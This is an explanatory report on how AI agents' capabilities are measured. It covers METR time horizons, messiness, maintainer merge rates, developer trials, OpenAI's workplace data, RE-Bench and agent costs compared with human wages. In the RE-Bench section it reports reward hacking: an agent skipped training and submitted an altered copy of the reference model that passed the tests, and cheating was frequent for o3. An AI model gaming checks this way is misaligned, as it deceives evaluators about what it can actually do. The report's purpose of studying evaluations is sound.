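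As a rule of thumb, five points on the ECI equal one doubling of METR's horizon, so a ten-point rise would take a model's horizon from five minutes to 20 minutes, or from five hours to 20 hours. Both count as equal advances on the ECI, although the second adds 60 times as much time. Unlike an index score alone, the horizon at least shows what kind of task each advance brings within reach.

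## How far the results carry over to real work

METR can measure a time horizon only on tasks that work as tests. An employer wants to know whether an agent could take over part of someone's job, and jobs differ from test tasks in ways that mostly make the jobs harder.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR itself acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes its list. Every task needs a result that a program can score, which rules out much of the work in which somebody has to decide what a good result would be. The agents have no colleagues to coordinate with and no competitors reacting to what they do. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, such as money or time on an expensive machine.

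A single error seldom ruins a test task, partly because METR would have had to pay for more human attempts at tasks that were easy to ruin. The task environment also usually changes only when the agent changes it, whereas a programmer at a company may find that a colleague has rewritten the file they were working on overnight.

Test tasks also come with full instructions, since neither the agents nor METR's baseliners know the project beforehand. If the shop owner's database job were a test task, the instructions would specify which address to keep when two records for the same customer have different ones. The real owner may never have thought about it, and a good programmer would ask.

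Switching to another benchmark would not remove these differences. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

Witkin adds that a model may have seen some of METR's tasks in training. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the original suite, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of those have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks. These counts don't show how much prior exposure raised any score. But a company's internal work has no published answers, so any help a model got from memory would not carry over to it.

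### What METR found on messier tasks

To measure how much realism matters, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness factors" and gave every task of a minute or longer one point for each factor it had. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, one factor is the need to coordinate several streams of work in real time.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the agents' average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. A task with a messiness score of eight would therefore have a success rate about 40 percentage points lower than an equally long task with a score of three. At METR's usual slope, doubling a task's length lowers an agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points, so one point of messiness has roughly the same effect as making the task 45% longer.

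Witkin notes that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The 30% figure is out of date, because the leading time horizon has since grown from about an hour to about a work week. The argument is still worth taking seriously, because even the messiest half of METR's suite was fairly tidy. The average task scored about three out of 16 for messiness and none scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15, so their results can't show how agents would do on work that messy.

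METR also found that success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is the best reply to Witkin. Messiness seems to shorten the horizon at any given time without slowing its growth, at least within the narrow range that METR tested.

### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

A program that scores code usually runs it and checks the output, but a person who has to maintain the code also cares whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

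METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) compares automated tests with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the project's own tests in 38% of its attempts, but reviewers found none of the results good enough to merge into the project as they were. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and badly formatted code. The results that passed would have needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task.

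The agent had some success by the test's standard but none by the project's. Neither standard measures its usefulness well, because a result that saves two thirds of the work is still useful. The sample is also small, at about seven tasks' worth of passing results.

METR then ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

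The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore reported the agents' results as a share of that 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The rejected changes had poor code quality, broke other parts of the program, or failed to fix the original problem.

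A stricter standard for success can shorten a time horizon by more than half. The agent from the earlier worked example has a two-hour horizon, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. If maintainers accept three quarters of its solutions that pass the tests, whatever the task length, its horizon for accepted work is 54 minutes. If they accept only half, it has practically no 50% horizon, because it would have to pass the tests every time to get half its work accepted.

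METR warns against treating the rejections as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. A human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise, and these agents had neither. The study is good evidence that passing a benchmark is a lower standard than getting code merged, but the agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the size of the difference may have changed since.

### Did AI make developers faster?

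Researchers can measure whether people finish their work sooner with AI, rather than judge agents' output. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

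The slowdown can be reconciled with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take newcomers to the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers mainly used, had a horizon of about an hour. On small repairs, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, the horizon would be only 3 to 12 minutes for people who knew the code as well as these developers, whose tasks typically took much longer.

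Unlike the first trial, METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, so these estimates alone do not justify the conclusion.

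METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving on the other seven is 14%.

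Many developers also now run several agents at once. If a developer runs three two-hour tasks side by side and all finish after two hours, each task still seems to have taken two hours, although the developer has done three times as much. METR considers the trial's design unreliable for these reasons and is changing it. The 19% slowdown remains a sound result about early-2025 tools, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

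### OpenAI's record of its own agents

AI companies can also study how agents perform on real work assigned by their staff. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026. The November report contains the success rates given earlier, which rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and reached 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI explained its original method in September. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts past sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

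Leaving out unclear cases can change the measured success rate a great deal. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the success rate without the unclear tasks is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear tasks are probably not a random sample, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is sound.

OpenAI updated its method for November to count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This standard is demanding for ordinary work, where people often start with a short instruction and expect to add to it. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% success rate without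 help would mean that more than 70% of such tasks succeeded with or without help.

Success depended more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. OpenAI reports that from August to October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The rate was 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

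These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because a success rate can rise when people delegate different work. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, increasing monitoring from none of the work to two fifths of it would raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in monitoring. But a shift that large within one length band seems unlikely, so better agents probably account for much of the rise.

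Delegation can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate even though the agents have improved. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same set of tasks.

Figures from other companies may use different definitions. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, not a share of work, so the two figures don't show which company's agents are better.

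### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares workplace data with what the benchmarks imply. In the workplace data, OpenAI's agents could do tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and converted to METR's scale are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

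Those ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours, neither of which METR measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Both longer figures come from extending the rule that five index points equal one doubling. Compared with the measured four hours, which are for a different model, the gaps would still be very large, at 15 and 27 times.

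Measuring at 80% success instead of 50% also widens the gap. At 50%, METR's horizon of a work week is about 18 times as long as the 2 hours 15 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply. The gap is wider at 80% because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer in OpenAI's workplace data than in METR's. When failures depend heavily on something other than length, an agent also fails fairly often on short tasks, so its 80% horizon becomes very short.

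Ambiguous or impossible requests would limit an agent's success rate however short the tasks were. METR checks that its tasks can be solved, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist. If nobody could complete 20% of requests, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's two October success rates and assumes that the same share of requests is impossible at both lengths.

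| Requests nobody could complete | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | Gap to 8.8 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 32 times |
| 10% | 3 h 1 min | 26 min | 20 times |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min | 12 times |
| 30% | 5 h 40 min | 1 h 18 min | 7 times |

Naam already adjusted the 16 minutes for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so the table shows how sensitive the result is and doesn't replace Naam's estimate. Even if three requests in ten were impossible, a sevenfold gap would remain, which supports Naam's view that the adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusion.

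Experts work faster than newcomers, which could explain more of the gap. METR's scale uses newcomers' times, so if OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code, the same job would count as much longer on METR's scale. Naam accepts that people expected this to make a difference of up to ten times. A tenfold correction would turn 16 minutes into 2 hours 40 minutes and cut the gap from 33 times to about three. A fivefold correction, the low end of METR's ratios for small repairs, would leave a gap of nearly seven times.

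Whether such a correction is right depends on whose working time OpenAI's classifier estimates. If it estimates a competent newcomer's time, the two scales already match and something else must explain the full gap.

Both the benchmark and the workplace data cover a selected set of tasks. Benchmark designers choose work that a program can score, which is also the easiest work for companies to train models on. Researchers at OpenAI choose what to delegate, and may do quick, easy jobs themselves because explaining them would take as long as doing them. The workplace data also probably cover a mixture of models and settings, while the benchmark estimate describes one strong model.

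Some of the gap almost certainly reflects real weakness in the agents. TechRadar reports that work completed by agents at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that agents struggle with planning experiments and software quality. METR's maintainers found similar faults in code that had passed its tests.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark's 80% horizon as the length of job an agent can do reliably at work. The stronger claim, that benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33 to 41, depends on counting several differences in measurement as failures of the agents. A plausible correction for expertise alone could bring that factor closer to three to seven. Someone could settle much of this by taking a few hundred of the delegated tasks, removing the impossible ones, and measuring how long paid newcomers take to do the rest.

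### Tests of judgement

These measurements are also limited because nearly all of them use tasks that somebody has already chosen and described. Deciding what to do is a large part of research, and it is hard to test because it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. It is also hard to train for, because reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, as Newsroom America explains.

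Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither result translates into hours. A total of zero useful evaluations also doesn't show how close a model came, so the test will show progress only once some model succeeds. METR's staff, who design evaluations for a living, may also set a higher standard than most employers would. But the same models can complete programming tasks of about a work week, so it is unsafe to assume that an agent with a long horizon can also decide what work is worth doing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

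Researchers at OpenAI describe their own agents similarly, though this may soon change. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

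## Comparing people and agents on equal time: RE-Bench at 2, 8 and 32 hours

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in November 2024, gives people and agents the same number of hours on the same problem and compares how good their results are. METR's time horizon instead measures how long tasks can get before an agent fails half of them. METR built RE-Bench to give early warning of AI systems that could automate AI research.

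### Seven problems in machine learning

Neev Parikh of METR describes RE-Bench's seven problems in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Participants write a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU), speed up a script that trains a language model, repair a language model with a scrambled vocabulary table, and build a language model without basic operations such as division. They also use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run more than five times as large, train the old model GPT-2 to answer questions, and set up GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

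In the script problem, participants receive a working program that copies a language model, converts it to another format and fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data). They must make the program run faster without changing its output, and tests check the resulting model. The original program takes 300 seconds, and a solution by the problem's author takes 94. Participants can edit the program, run it, see their score and try again as often as time allows.

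METR gives the starting program a score of 0 and the task author's reference solution a score of 1. Participants who beat the reference score above 1, although the task authors spent far longer than eight hours on their solutions. Parikh explains that METR made the first improvements easy to find so that even weak agents would get some points. A rise from 0 to 0.3 therefore takes much less skill than a rise from 1 to 1.3.

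METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). The experts were professional contacts of METR's staff, METR job applicants, and graduate students, and METR matched them to problems in their own areas. Their attempts scored 0.64 on average, with 82% scoring above zero and 24% matching or beating the reference. The experts could use the internet and language models, so the benchmark compares an agent working alone with a person who has 2024's AI tools.

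### How best-of-k works

METR estimates the 32-hour human score from eight-hour attempts, because no expert worked on a problem for 32 hours. It uses a method called best-of-k, in which k separate attempts share the time budget and only the best one counts. For each problem, METR picks four people at random from those who spent eight hours on it and keeps their highest score, then repeats this many times and averages the results.

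Suppose six experts score 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 after eight hours each, an average of 0.63. The better of two experts scores 0.93 on average across the 15 possible pairs, which is the 16-hour score. The best of four scores 1.22 on average across the 15 possible groups of four, which is the 32-hour score. The score nearly doubles between 8 and 32 hours although nobody worked for more than eight, and all of the increase comes from differences between the six people.

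One person who actually worked for 32 hours might do better or worse than that. They would remember what they learned on the first day, but a weak expert would not become a strong one by the fourth day. METR acknowledges that its figures beyond eight hours may not represent what people would achieve with more time.

The 32-hour human score also depends on very few people. METR had 71 attempts at seven problems, or about ten per problem. If it picks four people out of ten, the highest score will come from one of the two best in two thirds of the samples.

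METR can split an agent's budget into much shorter runs, each starting from scratch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 30-minute runs and OpenAI's o1-preview with two-hour runs, so an eight-hour budget meant 16 runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four for o1-preview. Parikh says that 16 fresh starts did much better than one long run because the agents made progress within minutes but then got stuck repeating an approach that wasn't working.

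The table uses invented numbers to show how much an agent's score can depend on how its total time is divided into runs. The agent scores 0.6 when it finds a good idea and much less when it doesn't.

| Length of each run | Chance that a run scores 0.6 | Score otherwise | Expected best score, 8-hour budget | Expected best score, 32-hour budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10% | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
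| 2 hours | 25% | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

With 30-minute runs, the chance that all 16 miss the good idea is 0.9^16, or about 19%. The expected best score is therefore 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.51. One eight-hour run takes the same total time and scores 0.36 on average, so the short runs give the better result even though each averages only 0.15.

How the total time is divided into runs also changes how much the agent seems to gain from extra time. Going from 8 to 32 hours adds 0.09 to the score with the shortest runs and 0.19 with the longest. METR had no separate practice problems for choosing the run length, so the agents' scores may be slightly too high.

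Best-of-k is fair only if the agent can tell which of its attempts was best. It can on most of the problems, because participants may check their scores as they work. The exception is the problem about predicting training settings, where an agent that makes many guesses may get one right by luck. METR left that problem out for this reason when it tested DeepSeek-V3.

Best-of-k also requires that failed attempts can be undone. On RE-Bench, METR resets the computer, but an agent that has emailed a customer the wrong invoice can't undo the mistake. Parikh expects best-of-k to fail completely on work of that kind, so an agent's RE-Bench score is poor evidence of how it would do on such work.

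### People and agents in 2024

Wijk and colleagues introduced RE-Bench in a 2024 paper. They reported that the best agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours. People were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. These results are for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now about two years old.

The fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds. Parikh explains that people spend most of the first two hours understanding the problem and looking up methods, so they have little to show by then. Suppose they average 0.05 and an agent scores 0.20. The agent's score is four times as high, but the gap is only 0.15. If people averaged 0.02 instead, the agent's score would be ten times theirs. At 32 hours, scores of 1.2 and 0.6 would give a ratio of only two, but the gap would be 0.6, four times as wide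 as at two hours.

METR's instructions may have lowered the early human scores further. METR asked the experts for a good score at two hours and the best possible score at eight, and it acknowledges that aiming for both may have lowered both scores.

The rate at which each score rises with added time is more informative. Parikh puts the best agents of 2024 at about 0.6 with a budget of 64 hours, slightly below the 0.64 that people averaged with eight. The agents therefore needed more than eight times as many hours to match an average expert's day of work. Someone who saw only the two-hour result would have expected agents to need less time than people.

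This comparison of slopes is most reliable between two and eight hours, where the human score rose because people kept working. Beyond eight hours, the human score rises only because METR picks the best result from a larger group of people. The agents' scores rise similarly, because a larger time budget allows more runs of the same length. So the 32-hour results show that the best of four experts was far ahead of the best of many agent runs, but not that people make better use of a fourth day.

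The experts' scores also varied widely around their average. With eight hours, the leading agents ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human attempts. Parikh thinks they would have ranked lower against the world's best engineers, many of whom work at AI companies and were unavailable to METR. On the GPU program, however, o1-preview produced the best solution of any participant, human or AI.

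### What equal hours leave out

The RE-Bench paper also reports costs, which the interviewer at The Cognitive Revolution reads out. An agent used 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens in an average eight-hour run, at a cost of $123. METR paid its experts about 15 times as much for the same eight hours, which is roughly $1,850. (The transcript has $855, but that doesn't fit the ratio and is probably an error.)

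At those rates, an hour cost about $230 for an expert and $15 for an agent. For the price of eight hours of an expert's time, METR could have run an agent for about 120 hours, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured agents more than the comparison at equal time did.

The agents' price advantage shrinks when both people and agents need expensive equipment. Some of the problems use up to six GPUs, which cost $96 for eight hours at the interviewer's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Adding that to both bills cuts the ratio of human to agent cost from 15 to about 9. Best-of-k doesn't avoid this expense, because the user pays for every run, not just the best one.

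Equal total hours can also mean different waiting times. An agent's 32-hour budget may consist of 64 half-hour runs. With enough GPUs, all 64 could run at once and finish in 30 minutes. Four experts working at the same time would take eight hours to use the same budget. A company in a hurry might therefore prefer the agents even where they score lower, as long as the score is good enough.

METR notes that its RE-Bench results also depend on how fast the model's provider returns tokens. If a provider doubled that speed, the agent could try more things in the same eight hours and might score higher, with no change to the model.

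### From 0.6 to 1.27

In February 2025, METR reported that DeepSeek-V3 ranked at the 24th percentile of human experts with eight hours. The model needed about 16 hours to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in one. METR also said that simple strategies using a lot of inference could do surprisingly well, and that its tasks might be nearing saturation for some types of agents.

Google DeepMind has since used RE-Bench to check whether its models could automate AI research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a 32-hour budget divided into 16 two-hour runs. The company made 24 runs on each problem, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random and kept the best score from each draw. It left out two of the seven problems because they need internet access. On the problem about training settings, it used the average score instead of the best.

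Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench and that its successor reached 1.27 in Deep Think mode. A score of 1 is the reference solution's score, which only about a quarter of the experts' attempts matched. Google DeepMind calls the scores "human-normalised", which could mislead readers into thinking that 1 is the average expert's score.

These results suggest that the point at which people overtake agents had risen to about 32 hours by February 2026, from a little under eight hours in late 2024. This is a rough estimate based on the figures above. With 32 hours, people scored twice as much as the best agents. Those agents scored about 0.6 with 64 hours, and so no more than that with 32, which puts the human score at about 1.2 at most. That is slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27.

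The estimate could easily be far off, because the human figure covers seven problems and Google DeepMind's tests covered five. With so few problems, a single one can change the average a lot. If the newer average covers the same five, the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 is a total gain of 1.15 points across them, which could come from a large improvement on one problem.

On the script problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the reference solution's 94. This doubles the reference's speed but not its score, although Google DeepMind describes it as double the score. The result is about 1.2 times the reference score if scoring depends on the number of seconds saved, or about 1.6 times if it depends on the ratio between the times.

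Results on this problem need careful checking for cheating. Parikh describes an agent that skipped the training and submitted an altered copy of the reference model, which passed the tests. METR later found unusually high rates of cheating on RE-Bench, especially by OpenAI's o3, and *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the script problem as the most hackable. Google DeepMind's model card doesn't explain how the company ruled out such shortcuts in the 47-second result.

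### Is RE-Bench saturated?

In METR's time horizon suite, a run on a RE-Bench problem passes if it matches the average expert's score, and nobody picks the best of several runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the pass rates from METR's public records.

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
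| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Best-of-k scores can hide how often individual runs fail. An agent that passes in 1% of its runs has a 47% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts, so it could get a respectable 32-hour score even if almost every run fell short. Extra attempts make little difference for Opus 4.6, since nearly every run matches an average expert's day of work.

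The 97% is hard to explain because Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours and, at METR's usual slope, should pass about 59% of eight-hour tasks. Its training may have included similar problems, or it may be unusually good at improving a program against a visible score. Seven problems are too few to determine the cause. A commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* similarly warned about ranking o3 by its results on five of these problems.

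For Opus 4.6, the pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench is saturated. The continuous scores can still rise, because a faster program or a more accurate model can always score higher, but the human data limits the comparison. Each problem has only about ten eight-hour expert attempts, so an 80-hour budget already includes all of them, and the human score can't rise at larger budgets. The experts also had AI tools from 2024, and people with current tools would probably score higher. To find the time budget at which people overtake today's agents, METR would have to recruit experts again and have some of them work for much longer than eight hours.

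A high score would still not show that an agent could replace researchers, because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of their work. Google DeepMind treats a low score as reassuring, since an agent that fails at that part is unlikely to speed up AI research much. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27 was below the company's alert threshold, which is meant to warn before a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

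RE-Bench has since become less prominent in published safety assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) gives no new RE-Bench score and refers instead to the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR has turned to studying AI research in the workplace, and in October 2026 it assessed how much AI was accelerating the work at Anthropic.

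## What agents cost compared with people

RE-Bench compares people and agents over equal hours, although METR paid about 15 times as much for an expert's hour as for an agent's. METR's time horizon doesn't account for cost, so when the longest time horizon rises, the cause may be a better model or a higher token limit for each run.

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan imagined an agent that costs $1 per minute of task length. A month-long task of 167 hours would then cost about $10,000, while a programmer on $50 an hour would do it for about $8,400. David Rein replied that under METR's limit of about 8 million tokens per run, agents were at least ten times cheaper than qualified people on the longer tasks. But he expects very long tasks to become expensive, and thinks evaluators will then need to measure cost and success rate together.

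METR's token limit has varied between models. METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, its highest limit at the time, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The higher limit probably explains little of that increase, because the scaffold used more tokens per action with this model and tokens beyond the first 5 million brought only modest gains.

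### How performance changes with spending

METR plots a model's time horizon against the tokens or dollars each run may use, to check whether the model would benefit from a higher limit. Any run unfinished at a given limit counts as a failure. For example, a run that solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a limit of 2 million and as a success at 5 million.

The line for people on these charts is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb and then level off. Some jump again at the end, because the scaffold prompts the model to submit its work when its tokens are about to run out. The model may therefore be making progress during the flat stretch just before a jump, even though the curve doesn't show it.

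This table shows how the cost of a hypothetical agent changes along its curve. The last column divides the spending limit by the horizon to give the cost per hour of human time.

| Spending limit per run | 50% horizon | Cost per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 minutes | $10 |
| $4 | 1 hour | $4 |
| $20 | 2 hours | $10 |
| $200 | 2 hours 30 minutes | $80 |

The agent costs least per hour of horizon when spending is limited to $4 a run. Raising the limit from $20 to $200 adds only half an hour to the horizon and makes each hour of horizon eight times as expensive. METR would publish a horizon of about two and a half hours because it wants to know the best a model can do at any cost, but most companies would set the limit well below $200.

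### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks how this hourly cost is changing as horizons grow. If horizons and the cost per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, each new leading agent is less competitive with people on cost than the last, even though the horizons on METR's chart keep rising.

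Ord read the costs from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, marking two points on each agent's curve. He could not use METR's total spending on each model because METR runs models well past the point where their performance levels off, and further past it for some models than for others.

The "sweet spot" is the point with the lowest hourly cost, like the $4 row in the table. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before this point and by less than 1% after it. The "saturation point" is where the plateau starts, which Ord defines as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

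At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the plateau, where Grok 4 rises to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much (about $240 instead of $10).

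Across the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs at both points. Ord concludes that unsustainable spending on inference explains part of METR's trend, and that practical uses of agents will increasingly lag behind that trend.

Ord's evidence about single models is stronger than his evidence for a trend. The chart covers only a few models, and he compared their costs with their horizons, not with their release dates. METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, and Ord suspects these estimates are several times too high. If o3's estimated cost of $350 an hour is three times too high, the true cost is about $117, slightly less than the engineer's. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, shows the same correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Ord later described his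 result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The reply from Redwood Research

A reply on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disputes the trend. For tasks at a model's 50% horizon, it estimates that the model's cost is roughly 3% of the human cost, a share that has not risen over time. In METR's original measurements, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at $143.61 an hour, the pay of a typical Google engineer.

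Much of the gap between 3% and Ord's highest figures could come from the choice of point on the curve. Ord uses a human wage of $120 an hour, and 3% of that is $3.60, which is within his range for the sweet spots and well below all the costs he gives for the plateau.

The cost comparison also depends on how an evaluator counts failed runs. For example, an agent might attempt a two-hour task ten times, with a limit of $100 per run. Five runs might succeed, at costs of $10, $15, $20, $40 and $90, while the other five use the full $100 and fail. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $240.

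| Way of charging | Cost | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful run | $35 | 15% |
| Spending limit for one run | $100 | 42% |
| All ten runs, divided by five successes | $135 | 56% |

METR's figure for successful runs corresponds to the first row. Ord's hourly costs correspond to the second if METR's dollar curves treat unfinished runs as its token curves do. The second row overstates the cost of an average run but leaves out the cost of retrying after a failure. The third row is the "cost-of-pass", which METR describes in a note on measures of ability as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. It comes closest to what a buyer pays for a working result, if each new attempt has the same chance of success. On tasks that an agent never solves, further attempts only add to the cost.

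Someone also has to check which runs failed. METR's own programmers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each agent's solution to a real issue in their code. At $150 an hour, that adds about $9 per run, which is small for a two-hour task but could exceed the agent's cost on a short one.

The wage affects the comparison just as directly. A run that costs $60 on a one-hour task costs half as much as Ord's engineer, but more than a METR baseliner paid $50 an hour. But changing the wage would not create or remove a trend, because it changes every model's percentage by the same factor. Including the cost of failed runs would also barely affect a trend, as long as every model is measured at a 50% success rate and its failed runs cost about as much as its successful ones. The disagreement about the trend therefore depends mainly on where each model is measured on its curve and whether the prices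 are right.

Agents probably do most of the tasks within their reach for a small fraction of the human cost, but tasks near the limit of their time horizon are probably much more expensive. Ord's data are too limited to show that the cost of tasks near the limit is rising with each generation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that he included only models that were the best available at release, whereas the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold per year.

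Total spending can still grow quickly when each task is cheap. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. By October, according to TechRadar, the median had reached $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending $23,000. At $120 an hour, $2,400 pays for 20 hours of human work, so the median researcher's agents would have to replace more than 20 hours of work a day to be cheaper than people. This is possible for someone who runs several agents at once, but the spending figures alone don't show whether it happens.

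### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and people make the same amount of progress. The agent achieves more per dollar on smaller budgets, and people do on larger ones. The measure suits problems where the result can keep improving, such as making a program faster. The budget should include the cost of experiments as well as tokens and wages.

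To find the expenditure horizon, METR plots the agent's score against dollars spent and does the same for people. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the agent and human scores after spending x dollars, the horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x).

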